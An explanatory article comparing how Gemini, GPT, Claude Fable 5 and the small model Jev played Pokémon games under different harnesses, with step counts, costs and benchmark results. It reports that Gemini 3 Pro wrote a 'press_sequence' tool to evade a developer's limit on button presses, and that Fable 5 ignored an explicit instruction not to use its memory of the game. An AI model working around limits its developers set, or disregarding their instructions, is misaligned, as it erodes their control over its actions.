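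## Later Gemini and GPT runs: tools written by the model, and tools taken away

Hershey kept Claude's harness simple and waited for better models. Zhang started with a much more extensive harness and spent the following year removing parts of it. After the two Blue runs of 2025, he replaced the pathfinding and boulder agents with general tools that let Gemini write its own. In early 2026 Gemini finished Blue again, this time without the minimap as well. The GPT stream is less well documented than the other two, but its step counts are much lower.

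### General tools in place of specialist agents

Zhang next ran Gemini on the hard mode of Yellow Legacy, a fan-made rework of Pokémon Yellow with stronger opponents. *Continual Harness*, by Karten and colleagues, dates Gemini's win over the game's Elite Four to August 2025 and its completion of Pokémon Crystal to November.

From Yellow Legacy onward, Gemini could define an agent by writing a prompt for a second instance of the model, which it could then call when needed. It could also run code it had written, save that code as a named tool, and edit a notepad. None of these abilities is specific to Pokémon. Gemini now had to identify a problem, decide what would help, write it, and remember to use it, whereas in Blue, Zhang had identified the problems and decided which agents would solve them.

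Gemini built route-finders, battle strategists and scripts for repetitive jobs without Zhang asking it to. It kept revising its tools throughout the Yellow Legacy run. Most of the revisions were to a few tools for navigation and battles.

The best-documented tool is the battle strategist, an agent that recommended what to do in battle. Karten and colleagues compare 14 versions of its prompt from the Elite Four stage. The version at turn 138,119 was a long chain of checks, many of which could veto a move. About 800 turns later, Gemini restructured the prompt four times within a dozen turns and soon afterwards replaced it with a much shorter one. Gemini then added rules for reading on-screen text and predicting the opponent, and the prompt grew again. By turn 156,631, Gemini had split the work between a "master" agent and five named checks that the master could call.

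Gemini needed around 20 attempts at the Elite Four, reaching the Champion four times and winning the fourth fight. The win doesn't prove that rewriting the prompts helped, because Gemini's Pokémon may have become stronger between attempts, and one of so many attempts might have succeeded by luck. Zhang could test the prompts by running an early version and a late one many times each from the same saved battle. The 14 versions span more than 22,000 turns, well over half of Gemini's second run in Blue, so any improvement from the new prompts was slow.

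### 1,003 turns in a menu

The general tools also gave Gemini new ways to get stuck. On 29 August 2025, it was trying to use Fly to reach the Power Plant. It kept overshooting in the menu where the player picks a Pokémon, so it deleted an older menu tool and wrote a new one, `fly_menu_navigator`. The tool was supposed to work out the next button, which the harness would then press automatically. Gemini also added a note to trust the tool's output.

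To run a tool of this kind, Gemini had to put the word "tool" in its list of buttons. It put "Down" there instead, to scroll down, so the harness pressed Down without running the tool. Gemini interpreted this as the tool having run and returned Down, and it sent the same request 842 times.

Gemini's written reasoning seemed sensible throughout. At one point it completed a self-assessment, noted the risk of confirmation bias, and then wrote that it would use the tool to take another step towards the Power Plant. After 1,003 turns, or about three and a half hours, the cursor returned to Lavender Town, where it had started. Gemini correctly concluded that the Power Plant was not on the list and walked there. The list has only about a dozen places, so either the cursor had already cycled through it many times or most of the presses had done nothing.

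Karten and colleagues attribute much of this to Gemini's assumption that its tool worked. The harness was also partly at fault, because it accepted a faulty request without reporting an error. Claude's navigator, by contrast, returned an error message when it could not find a path. A one-line message that the tool had not run would probably have ended Gemini's misunderstanding within a few turns, though Gemini would still have had to find out that flying to the Power Plant is impossible.

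### Who gets the credit for a tool the model wrote?

A route-finder that Gemini has saved becomes part of its harness, but unlike Zhang's pathfinding agent, it is also evidence about the model, because Gemini had to recognise that it needed a route-finder and get it to work. The 842 presses of Down show that success was not guaranteed. Later experiments by the same group support this, since the weakest Gemini model they tested did worse with a harness it could rewrite than with a bare one.

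The model shouldn't get all the credit, because Zhang had to allow it to run code, and a route-finder needs a map of which tiles the character can enter. Claude's harness on Hershey's stream offered no comparable way to write tools during play. Claude models are good programmers and might well have built a route-finder if the harness had let them, so their slow progress through mazes doesn't show that they lacked the ability to build one.

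The other reason is that code can cover up a weakness. Search algorithms are standard textbook material, and a model that has learned to write one can get through a maze it couldn't solve by looking at the screen. A run that uses such a script can still show whether Gemini can finish a long task with ordinary software tools, but it doesn't show how well Gemini understands space.

The fairest way to compare models is probably to give them the same general tools at the start and count whatever they build as their own work. Zhang did this in Pokémon Crystal.

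### Gemini 3 Pro against Gemini 2.5 Pro in Crystal

Crystal is about twice as long as Red. The player collects eight badges in each of two regions and can then fight a hidden final opponent, also called Red. Zhang started the race the day after publishing his first impressions of Gemini 3 Pro, according to his write-up, *Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal*.

Gemini 3 Pro won all 16 badges and beat the Elite Four, the Champion and Red in 17 days. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with "Operation Zombie Phoenix"* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro had four badges at that point. Both models played the same game in the same harness, though Gemini 3 Pro lost more time to downtime because Google's servers for it were often overloaded. The tools the models wrote also diverged as the race went on, but that difference came from the models themselves.

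The largest gap between the two Gemini models came at the Olivine Lighthouse, a tower with pits in its floors. Gemini 3 Pro at first treated the pits as dangerous, but when it ran out of safer ideas it stepped into one and found the way through. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept returning to false assumptions and took 16,403 turns to reach the Fog Badge, normally the fourth badge. Claude Opus 4.5 was stuck for weeks in Silph Co. for a similar reason.

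Gemini 3 Pro also used the screenshots. In the eighth gym, the player drops boulders through holes in the floor, and the game-state data did not show which boulders had already fallen. Gemini 3 Pro was stuck in a loop until it checked the screenshot. It also estimated opponents' health from the bars on the screen, because the harness did not report that health as text. In Blue, Gemini 2.5 Pro had played about as well without screenshots as with them, so this is a clear improvement in the model.

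In battle, Gemini calculated expected damage, taking the weather into account, and tried to save health for later fights. Quantum Zeitgeist reports that it never lost a battle. Karten and colleagues make the same claim in one place, but elsewhere limit it to the battles at the end of the game. Gemini planned the fight with Red, which took seven hours, in several stages and named the plan "Operation Zombie Phoenix".

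Its most inventive tool got around a limit on button presses. Zhang did not allow complicated button sequences in one turn, which made typing a Pokémon's name slow. But the harness automatically pressed whatever buttons a custom tool returned, so Gemini 3 Pro wrote a tool, `press_sequence`, that could return any sequence. A developer's limits may therefore not hold once a model can write its own tools, and anyone comparing turn counts would need to know when each model found the workaround.

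### The switch puzzle and the instruction to forget

Gemini 3 Pro took days to solve the puzzle in the Goldenrod Underground, where switches open and close a set of shutters, because it had skipped a post-battle conversation in which a character gives a hint it needed. It did have a good way to keep track of the shutters, a truth table in its notepad that listed which were open for each combination of switches. Opus 4.5 kept no such record in Cinnabar Mansion.

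Gemini 3 Pro often settled on a theory before checking it. It lost hours to the in-game radio because it assumed left and right would change the station, when the correct buttons were up and down. It also preferred to finish one task before starting another. Sometimes it realised it should rearrange its team but did nothing until the next battle had begun.

As in the second Blue run, Zhang's prompt told the models not to rely on what they remembered about the game. In passages quoted in the online discussion of *Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal*, Zhang says he asked Gemini 3 Pro about the shutter puzzle several times in a separate chat, and it usually gave the correct solution. He concludes that the prompt had suppressed this knowledge during the run.

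One commenter objected that the model might only be acting as if it didn't know the solution. That is possible, and another commenter suggested a good test, editing the game so that the puzzle has a different solution. If Gemini solved the altered puzzle about as quickly, its memory of the original could not explain the result. The days it spent in the Underground are fairly good evidence that, at least there, it was not simply following a remembered walkthrough.

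### How much faster was the newer model?

Quantum Zeitgeist reports that Gemini 3 Pro was two to eight times as fast as Gemini 2.5 Pro. The lower figure fits the early game, where Gemini 3 Pro reached the same points in about half as many turns. It also used around 60% fewer tokens.

The higher figure depends on a projection, because Gemini 2.5 Pro never finished. Gemini 3 Pro used 1.88 billion tokens in its 17 days. Gemini 2.5 Pro would have needed an estimated 69 days and more than 15 billion tokens, about four times as many days and eight times as many tokens. The 69-day estimate almost exactly matches a constant pace, since Gemini 2.5 Pro earned four badges in 17 days and at that rate would have needed 68 days to earn 16.

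If that is how Zhang arrived at the number, it is a rough guess, because it effectively assumes that Gemini 2.5 Pro would run into an obstacle as bad as the lighthouse every few badges. The model might have done better, or it might have met a puzzle it could not solve at all.

Aigazine, a news site, reports instead that Gemini 3 Pro beat Red after about 24,178 turns and Gemini 2.5 Pro finished after 42,108. The claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro finished contradicts the four badges and probably comes from misreading a chart. The 42,108 may be the number of turns it had taken when the race ended. Over 17 days, that would be about 35 seconds per turn, close to its pace in Blue.

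Commenters also objected that each model had only one run, and that another lucky guess in the lighthouse could have changed the results considerably. Luck is unlikely to explain a gap of 12 badges, but it could easily turn a ratio of three into a ratio of six. A second run would be expensive. One commenter calculated that Gemini 3 Pro's run alone would cost $22,560 if all 1.88 billion tokens were priced as output tokens. The real cost was probably lower, because input tokens are cheaper.

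The other objection was that Google might have trained the new model on Pokémon, or on accounts of where the old one had failed. Google's chief executive had publicised the Blue run, so the company clearly cared about the result. Such training would make the race less informative about general reasoning, but it would still be a difference between the models. The race remains the clearest case among the streams in which the model, rather than the harness, explains the difference in results.

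### Blue again, without the minimap

Viewers had criticised Zhang's harness for being too elaborate, and after the Crystal run he simplified it further. Around March 2026, Gemini finished Pokémon Blue with no minimap, no ready-made agents for routes or boulders, and no prepared data on which tiles the character could enter. It could still write Python scripts to plan routes.

A follower of the Claude stream considers this harness comparable to Claude's. Gemini's screenshots no longer marked the walkable tiles, as Claude's still did, but Gemini could run code, which Claude could not. A script needs a map to find a route, so Gemini presumably had to work out the layout of each area from what it saw and enter it into the script itself. The models in *Research Notes* could not do this a year earlier, so Gemini must have become much better at it, unless other game-state data still helped.

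The run left little public record, and its length is uncertain. In *The PokeAgent Challenge*, published that same month, Karten and colleagues mention that Gemini 3 Pro completed a game in 173 hours, but they don't say which game. The figure could refer to this run. It could also refer to the Crystal race without the downtime, since 24,178 turns in 173 hours works out to about 26 seconds per turn, which is a normal pace.

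Gemini 2.5 Pro had relied on labels, a minimap and a pathfinding agent. Less than a year later, a Gemini model finished without them, though exact figures for that run are missing. Claude Opus 4.7 finished Red about two months after that, so by the spring of 2026 the two companies' models performed similarly on thin harnesses. Gemini's large lead in 2025 therefore probably owed more to Zhang's harness than to the model.

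Karten and colleagues have since published the code of the harness that Gemini used in Blue, Yellow Legacy and Crystal, so in principle anyone can now run Claude or GPT in it. The main obstacle is cost because, according to the same follower, the developers of the three streams each get free tokens only for their own company's models.

### o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1

The GPT stream began on 27 May 2025, with OpenAI's o3 playing Pokémon Red. Dexerto's *OpenAI is playing Pokemon Red live on Twitch* says the goal of finishing the game was split into smaller objectives. In the thread *Livestream* on OpenAI's forum, a user reported that o3 won its first badge after 710 steps and about 12 hours, compared with 5,000 steps for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 35 hours for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

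For comparison with these 710 steps, 2,000 steps in *Research Notes* typically got o3 and the other models no further than Viridian Forest, which comes before the first gym. The GPT stream's harness therefore probably helped a great deal, though some luck may also have been involved.

After the first badge, o3 slowed down. Popverse's *There's an AI currently playing Pokémon Red on Twitch* reported that it had three badges after almost 150 hours and concluded that it was doing poorly. But o3 finished the game in a little over 15 days, or about 360 hours. If this was the same run, it won the other five badges and the final battles in about 210 hours, so its pace over the first three badges was a poor predictor of its later pace.

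GPT-5 then finished Red in August in about a third as many steps. It used a tactic common among children, training one Pokémon until it could beat everything and neglecting the other five. A TechRadar writer thought GPT-5 had won by brute force. The tactic suits a language model because it removes most decisions about the team and leaves less to remember.

GPT-5.1 finished Crystal later in 2025. The table compares the GPT runs with Gemini 3 Pro's.

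| Model | Game | Steps | Time | Average time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Red | 18,184 | Over 15 days | At least 71 seconds |
| GPT-5 | Red | 6,470 | About 7 days | About 93 seconds |
| GPT-5.1 | Crystal | 9,454 | 108 hours | About 41 seconds |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Crystal | About 24,178 | 17 days | About 61 seconds, with downtime |

GPT-5 took 64% fewer steps than o3, but its run still took roughly half as long because each step was slower. It may have reasoned for longer or pressed more buttons per step. The comparison between Gemini and GPT-5.1 in Crystal is even less certain. Gemini played until it beat the trainer Red, so the step counts are comparable only if GPT-5.1 also played that far rather than stopping at the Champion, about halfway through the game.

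Less is known about this harness than about the other two. Forum users estimated that o3 received around 50,000 tokens per turn, often just to press A once. They guessed that these included a managed memory text and data from the game, and that a separate agent looked for what had gone wrong. A follower of the Claude stream calls the harness behind GPT-5.1's run "fairly minimal", but gives much of the credit to a solid minimap and to prompts that made the model explore. Claude had no minimap, so this was still a good deal more help than Claude got. Winning harnesses of this period also let the model place markers on the map and call a navigator that planned by reasoning.

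The same follower estimated that 108 hours was only about three times what a human player would need for Crystal. At the time, Opus 4.5 had spent more than 300 hours on Red and was still far from finishing. GPT-5.1 may have been the better player, but we can't tell from these two runs by how much.

### Playing from the picture alone

By July 2026 the GPT stream had removed more help than Zhang had. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol beat FireRed with a vision-only harness, so everything it knew about the current state of the game came from the screen.

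The article is mainly about ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, but it describes a kind of help that wouldn't appear in a list of tools. The benchmark's official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time. It could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them. When the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

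OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and summarised messages instead of dropping them. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens. It received no map, navigator or extra game-state data in either case.

OpenAI sells the interface that provides these two settings and has an interest in recommending it. It doesn't report how much each setting contributed. But the same model played the same games both times, so the harness accounts for the gain. A Pokémon run is far longer than any of these puzzles, and losing its reasoning after each step should hurt a model's performance at least as much there. Two harnesses that supply only screenshots could therefore give a model very different chances of finishing the game.

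## Two runs of 2026 at opposite extremes: Claude Fable 5 with screenshots alone, and Jev with code doing most of the work

Claude Fable 5 had about the least help of any model that has finished a Pokémon game, and Jev had the most. Fable 5 played FireRed from screenshots, without a map, a navigator or game-state data. Jev, a small decision model, played Red by picking from lists of options, while ordinary code read the game's memory, set the goals and worked out the routes.

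### What Anthropic has disclosed about Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, a few weeks after Opus 4.7 had finished Red on Hershey's stream. The announcement covers the FireRed run in only half a sentence and a video caption. Anthropic writes that Fable 5 beat the game "with a minimal, vision-only harness". In the caption, under a time-lapse of the whole game, it adds that the model had only raw screenshots, with no maps, navigation aids or extra game-state information.

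Anthropic did not publish the run's code, number of steps, duration or cost. It also did not say how many attempts it made, so the run could be the only one or the best of twenty. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report of more than 300 pages on the model's tests, lists dozens of capability evaluations in its table of contents, none of them on Pokémon.

The announcement also doesn't say whether Fable 5 kept notes or the harness summarised its history. It almost certainly needed some such method, because a full game produces far more data than a context window can hold.

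Anthropic reports no earlier Claude model playing from screenshots alone, so it is also unclear how those models would have done in the same set-up. It states that they struggled with FireRed even when a harness gave them additional tools, but it gives no badge counts. According to the caption, earlier models needed a "complex helper harness", which is an odd description if it refers to the stream's harness, since Hershey deliberately kept that simple.

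Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* compares Fable 5 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which needed an overlay to make sense of the screen in Red. The comparison skips more than a year of Claude models, including the one that had just won. FireRed is also easier to read than Red because it has more detailed graphics and clearer exits. Running Opus 4.7 in FireRed with Fable 5's harness would show how much of the improvement came from the new model.

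### An independent run to the first badge

Qingze Hu, a Pokémon fan who had already built a harness, tried to check Anthropic's claim in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*. At each step, Fable 5 received one screenshot and its own notes, and could only press buttons and rewrite the notes. Every 20 steps, the harness replaced the history with a summary that the model wrote. Hu used a Chinese fan translation of FireRed, made one attempt and stopped it after 2,000 steps.

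Fable 5 won its first badge after 1,785 steps, at a cost of $65.40, and was on the road to Mt. Moon when the run ended. It learned some things about the terrain. On the first route it bumped into a ledge, searched along it for a gap and noted that ledges can only be crossed downwards. It kept that note through dozens of summaries and never tried to climb a ledge again.

This supports Anthropic's claim for the opening of the game. The places that stopped earlier Claude models come later, and it's hard to say how long a full run would take. Hu put the 2,000 steps at about a tenth of the main story, so at a constant pace the whole game would take 20,000 steps and cost $735. Scaling by the game's clock instead gives nearly 160,000 steps and $5,800, because the clock had advanced only 19 minutes and a person's full playthrough takes about 25 hours. Hu's own estimate is between the two, at tens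 of thousands of steps and a low four-figure sum.

Hu writes that the game never paused while the model was thinking, but the game clock recorded only 19 minutes in a session of almost seven hours, which suggests that the game was paused for most of it. This probably didn't matter much, because little happens in most of Pokémon until the player acts.

### How much of FireRed did Fable 5 already know?

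Hu was ready to publish the run as a simple success, then read the model's reasoning. At step 78, just after choosing its first Pokémon, Fable 5 wrote that its rival would pick Charmander and that it would have to collect "Oak's Parcel" from a shop in Viridian City. It did not receive the parcel until step 219. The screen was in Chinese, but the notes contained many English names of towns and characters.

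Hu had told the model in the prompt, in capitals, not to rely on its memory of Pokémon games. Zhang thought that a similar instruction had suppressed Gemini 3 Pro's knowledge in Crystal, but Hu's clearly did not stop this model from using what it knew. A developer can't remove that knowledge by leaving a walkthrough out of the prompt.

Fable 5 had evidently memorised the order of the game's errands, but Hu's logs contain no evidence that it had memorised the position of every wall. It still had to recognise doors, people and menus in the screenshots. Its memory probably supplied part of what a more extensive harness provides through a list of goals or a rough map, and it worked out the rest from what it saw.

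Hu then tried other games with the same model:

| Game | Steps | Furthest point | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FireRed | 2,000 | First badge, then Route 3 | $73.50 |
| Crystal | 763, over three attempts | The first route | Not reported |
| Sapphire | 2,000 | First badge, then the second gym leader | $93.87 |
| Team Rocket Edition | 2,000 | Middle of the first mission | $113.44 |

Hu attributes the failure in Crystal to memory, because the model knew the game's main errands but not its detailed script. The graphics may also have mattered. Crystal is a Game Boy Color game and looks much cruder than FireRed or Sapphire, which run on a later console, so its screenshots were harder for the same model to read.

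In Sapphire, Fable 5 again wrote down events before they happened. Throughout its notes it called the game Ruby, the sister version, so it had not checked the name against the screen. According to Hu's *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only*, the model won its first badge after about 1,110 steps, nearly 700 fewer than in FireRed.

Hu credits the faster pace mainly to two changes in the harness. The prompt no longer specified what the model should put in its notes, and Fable 5 used them for battle plans, a town map and instructions to itself. The harness also no longer included advice to keep button sequences short, and the average rose from 3.3 presses per step to 4.3. At those averages, the first badge took about 6,000 presses in FireRed and 4,700 in Sapphire. Steps fell by 38% but presses by only about 20%, so roughly half of the drop in steps came from making more presses per step.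 The rest could be due to the better notes or to the different game.

*Team Rocket Edition*, a fan-made game built on FireRed and released in January 2026, is the more informative test. Hu found no sign that Fable 5 knew its story. The graphics are familiar, so they cannot easily explain a poor result. In Hu's *The Brave Wanderer*, the model got as far as a person would in 40 to 60 minutes, compared with two and a half to three hours in FireRed. It wrote the word "blocked" 905 times, up from 264 in FireRed, and produced 80% more output tokens.

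Fable 5 was also bad at keeping track of places. At step 456, it stood in front of a Pokémon Center but walked on because it was looking for a warehouse. More than 1,100 steps later, it was sent on an errand to that Center and wrote down the destination, but did not connect it with the building it had seen. Near the end of the run, it had the errand in its notes but was still guessing where the Center might be. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had similarly lost track of exits in Cerulean City.

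Missing knowledge explains only part of the gap. Hu acknowledges that the first mission's warehouse maze is harder than FireRed's opening towns, and there was only one run of each game. Hu proposes a better test next, using the official FireRed with its geography rearranged so that the model would go the wrong way if it relied on memory.

A later model, Claude Fable 5.1, had similar trouble in the fan-made game Pokémon Brown. *宝可梦才是AI最严厉的父亲* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal NetEase, reports that it made 6,618 decisions in the first maze without getting out. The article doesn't describe the harness, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that Fable 5's success in finishing its game did not carry over to mazes in general.

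### Jev and the list of options

Jev reached the Hall of Fame in September 2026 after 16,150 decisions over 37 hours and 40 minutes. The run cost $1.65, or about a hundredth of a cent per decision. The same amount would have paid for about 45 steps of Fable 5 in Hu's FireRed run.

The code around Jev did most of what the other models had struggled with. It read the game's state from memory, so Jev did not need to interpret a picture. It also chose the current goal and computed routes with A*, a standard search algorithm. A* repeatedly selects the partial route with the lowest sum of distance travelled and estimated distance remaining, and extends it. If the estimate never exceeds the true distance, for instance because it ignores walls, the first complete route A* selects is the shortest possible.

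The code then turned the situation into a list of options, and Jev picked one. If the team is low on health and the next goal is a gym, the options might be to walk to the gym, heal first or train nearby. If Jev picks the gym, the code finds a route with A* and presses the buttons. A model that presses the buttons itself has to get every turn of that walk right and keep track of the goal, while the code handles both for Jev.

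The developer also tried letting Jev choose raw button presses, and it could not leave the first town. The model was the same, but its set of actions had changed. Jev could choose sensibly between prepared options but could not put together a route by itself, so the finished run is mainly evidence about the code.

Even the quality of Jev's choices is uncertain. If one of five options advances the story and wrong choices only waste time, picking at random finds it in five tries on average. The developer could test Jev's contribution by replacing it with a random picker, and then with a rule that always takes the first option. If either finished the game in a similar number of decisions, Jev would deserve almost no credit. Jev probably did best in battles, because bad choices there can lose the fight.

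Jev also had help from a much larger model, Claude Opus 5, which coached it when it got stuck, according to Downing. The developer brought in Opus 5 much as Zhang had stepped in himself during Gemini's first run in Blue. The $1.65 presumably covers only Jev's decisions, since Opus 5's help would quickly have cost that much.

Downing's headline contrasts Jev's win in under a week with chatbots that "stalled for months". The comparison is lopsided because the Claude models that stalled had to choose their own goals and find their own way through Silph Co. Not every language model took months, either, as GPT-5 finished Red in about seven days in 2025.

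### The same achievement by two different players

"Finished a Pokémon game" is true of both systems, but the work was divided very differently:

| Part of the work | Fable 5 in FireRed | Jev in Red |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the game | Model, from screenshots | Code, from memory |
| Setting goals | Model | Code |
| Finding routes | Model | Code, with A* |
| Pressing buttons | Model chooses each press | Code carries out the chosen option |
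| Remembering the plan | Model, probably with notes and summaries | Code |
| Getting out of dead ends | No outside help reported | Developer and Claude Opus 5 |

Both runs reached the credits, but that doesn't show which system is better suited to a given task, and neither do the usual statistics. Jev needed about two and a half times as many decisions as GPT-5 needed steps in the same game, yet it probably cost far less than any language model. Someone who wanted to finish the game for the least money would pick Jev, and someone who wanted an agent for an unfamiliar program with no readable memory would pick Fable 5.

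Fable 5's run shows that a Claude model can read FireRed's screens and stay on course well enough to complete the game without the aids that earlier runs relied on. Even if this was the best of many attempts, the model got through the caves without a map or navigator. The run doesn't show how reliably the model can do this, or that it could do the same in a game it had never read about. Jev's run shows that a very cheap model can make the remaining choices in Red once code handles perception, goals and navigation. It provides almost no evidence about whether Jev can stay coherent over a long run, because the code kept track of the plan.

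### Do models absorb their harnesses?

Logan Kilpatrick, who had mentioned the "different agent harness" when he announced Gemini's fifth badge, argues that models take over the functions of their harnesses. In Sequoia Capital's *Google DeepMind's Logan Kilpatrick*, a podcast interview recorded shortly after Google's 2026 developer conference, he says that a harness is often a couple of steps ahead of what the model can do by itself, but that the model then catches up and developers have to look for an advantage elsewhere. He expects models to take over much of today's agent harness within 12 months. Google offers its own harness, Antigravity, so it would benefit if developers stopped building theirs.

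Kilpatrick now uses "model" to mean the trained network together with the search tools, code execution and agent harness that the provider runs around it. A function can move into the network, or just from the developer's code to the provider's. The settings that tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 are an example of the second, because the network stayed the same. If both count as absorption, the claim is much easier to satisfy.

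Fable 5 is good evidence for the first kind. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped at three badges even with an overlay and a navigator, and Fable 5 finished a similar game without either. Gemini had also needed less help a few months earlier, when it finished Blue without a minimap.

But some of what Fable 5 had learned was probably specific to FireRed. Unlike a memorised route, a minimap works in any game whose memory the developer can read. In *Team Rocket Edition*, where Fable 5 lost track of a Pokémon Center it had already seen, a minimap would probably have helped a great deal. The model's vision had improved enough that it didn't need an overlay, but it could not fully replace a tool that records where things are.

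Memory is also the part of the harness that fits Kilpatrick's argument least well. In its announcement of Fable 5, Anthropic reports that access to files for notes improved the model's performance at the card game Slay the Spire three times as much as it improved Opus 4.8's. The newer model seems to have become better at using the files, which should have helped it less if it had absorbed their function.

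Work on other games shows a similar split. *Lumine 2* (Zou, 2026) describes an agent that plays modern games from raw pixels after training on more than 10,000 hours of play. It finished the main story of Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 hours and also completed an expansion that was not in its training data. The network has learned to see and move well enough that low-level control is no longer the main problem, but separate software still keeps its record of recent events. Zou traces the recurring failures to memory and to learning during play.

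Jev is another kind of counterexample, because its developer moved work from the model into code three months after Fable 5 had shown that a model could do without such code. Moving work into code will often remain the sensible choice for a task that someone understands well and wants to repeat cheaply. Opus 5's part in the project also suggests that better models may lead to more elaborate harnesses by making harnesses easier to build.

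The podcast's host, Sonya Huang, objected that companies build their own harnesses so that they can switch between providers. Kilpatrick replied that a general model should work with anyone's harness, and proposed a "Harness Bench" to measure how well each model adapts. Jev would score poorly on such a test, since it could finish Red when choosing from lists of options but could not leave the first town when pressing buttons. Fable 5 has managed with buttons and could almost certainly manage with Jev's lists too, though several cents a decision would be expensive for such simple choices.

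## Controlled tests that vary the model and the harness separately

Two runs on the streams usually differ in both the model and the harness. Researchers can separate their effects by running several models in one harness, or one model in several harnesses, from the same point in the same game. Seth Karten of Princeton University and his collaborators published tests of both kinds in 2026. Their benchmark, *The PokéAgent Challenge*, covers the opening of Pokémon Emerald and is also the source of the five-part scheme for describing harnesses. Their later paper, *Continual Harness*, tests whether a model can improve its own harness while it plays.

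### The race to the first gym

The benchmark runs from the start of Emerald, in Littleroot Town, to the player's win over the first gym leader, Roxanne. Karten and colleagues chose this short stretch to keep costs down and marked 15 milestones along it. The player has to meet a rival on Route 103, return to a professor's laboratory and find several other buildings, so walking in one direction does not work. A system's score is the percentage of milestones it reaches. On the Claude stream the whole stretch would count as one badge, so the milestones can reveal differences that a badge count misses.

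The benchmark gives the harness an image of the screen and some game-state data, such as the species, level and health of each Pokémon on the team. It omits other facts, including the state of puzzles and the position of moving obstacles, so the model still has to get some information from the image.

The streams pause the game while the model thinks. In this benchmark the game keeps running, and systems that reach all 15 milestones compete on completion time. A model that thinks for 30 seconds before each of 1,000 steps adds more than eight hours to its time. A system's time therefore depends on the model's speed as well as its decisions. An average human player takes 1 hour and 22 minutes, and the best speedrunner in the comparison took 18 minutes.

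### Five models in one harness

Karten and colleagues ran five models, including two Gemini models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in a harness they wrote for the task. In this harness, one instance of the model plans a rough route and calls on other instances for particular jobs. One handles battles, one solves gym puzzles, one works out why the player is stuck, and one checks whether an objective is complete before the main instance moves on. The harness also has a navigator that uses the A* search algorithm and a store of notes, and it summarises the history after about 20 steps.

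Gemini 3 Flash was the fastest, averaging about 2 hours 24 minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also reached every milestone, but its runs took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes and cost three to four times as much as Gemini's. GPT-5.2 was between the two on both time and cost.

Gemini and Claude used the same harness, so the gap between them can't come from one having a map that the other lacked. The harness could still have suited Gemini better. Google DeepMind helped to fund the project and Google provided computing support, so the developers may well have done most of their tuning with Gemini models. Timing the runs also favours Gemini 3 Flash, which Google built to be fast. Gemini 3 Pro, the larger model, took more time to cover the route but fewer actions, so it would have looked like the better player on the streams, where the game waits for the model.

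Claude's results also give a rare measurement of luck. With the same model, harness and game, its slowest run took more than three times as long as its fastest. Zhang's two Gemini runs in Blue differed by a factor of two. Luck probably evens out somewhat over a full game, because a player who loses hours in one cave may save them in the next. But a difference this large on such a short route is a good reason not to conclude much from a twofold difference between two single runs.

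### The same models in other harnesses

Karten and colleagues also tested Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, general agent programs from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that people mostly use for programming. All three received the game's picture, a map and data on the team, and could call a pathfinding tool. They did worse than the harness written for Pokémon, although they used the same underlying models. The programs often misjudged how far they had got in the game and then pursued the wrong objective.

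This is useful evidence about long-run coherence because the programs had enough help with navigation. According to the paper's comparison of the systems, they lacked a lasting store of notes and separate model instances to review the play. The test doesn't isolate the effect of either, since the prompts and planning also differed. It also compares a harness tailored to Emerald with programs that weren't tailored to any game.

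Karten and colleagues report that models without a harness achieved "effectively 0%" on this task. The models wandered, repeated failed actions or got stuck in conversations with other characters. The researchers conclude that models need modules for perception, memory, planning and action to make any progress.

That finding dates from March 2026 and applies to the models of the preceding winter. By June, Claude Fable 5 had finished FireRed from screenshots alone. It still had a harness by Anthropic's definition. *I replicated the vision only Pokemon run Anthropic showcased* quotes that definition, which includes the basic loop and context window management. FireRed is also a different game, and the emulator may have paused while the model was thinking. But within about three months, the strongest models no longer needed separate modules to describe the screen and plan the route.

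### What competitors did with the same task

The team also ran a competition on this task at NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference. Of the 22 teams with valid entries, six reached all 15 milestones. Some of the competition results appear here alongside the organisers' own.

| Player | Main method | Time to beat Roxanne |
|---|---|---|
| Best human speedrunner | | 18 minutes |
| Heatz (winner) | Small networks trained from scripts that a language model wrote | 40 minutes |
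| Hamburg PokéRunners | Reinforcement learning | 1 hour 15 minutes |
| Average human | | 1 hour 22 minutes |
| Anthonys | Language model in a harness | 1 hour 29 minutes |
| Deepest | Gemini 2.5 Flash in a harness | 2 hours 4 minutes |
| Organisers | Gemini 3 Flash in a harness | About 2 hours 24 minutes on average |
| Organisers | Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a harness | 6 hours 25 minutes to 20 hours 45 minutes |

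Deepest's entry is the most informative for comparing models and harnesses. It used Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model than the organisers' Gemini 3 Flash, but finished about 20 minutes sooner. It also had less map data, because its navigator could plan only over tiles the character had already seen, while the organisers' harness supplied a map.

In exchange, Deepest gave the model a guidebook with advice for each milestone, such as picking Mudkip as its first Pokémon because Mudkip has an advantage over Roxanne's team. The guidebook also included reference pictures of buildings that are hard to recognise. So a harness can make up for a generation of model progress, at least on a short route, if the developer builds in enough knowledge of the route.

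But more knowledge does not always help. When the organisers let their own agent search Pokémon wikis, it sometimes played worse because it retrieved contradictory advice or advice for a different version of the game. They left the wikis out of their tests. Gemini's search for Tea in Blue also came from information about a different version, in this case from its training data.

Deepest also took the fewest steps, 649, but needed about 11.5 seconds for each. The winner, Heatz, took 1,608 steps at about 1.5 seconds each. Heatz had used a language model to divide the task into subgoals and write scripts for them, then trained small networks to imitate and improve on the scripts. The language model's contribution therefore came mostly before the winning run, much as the code's did in Jev's run through Red.

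### Failure patterns by model family

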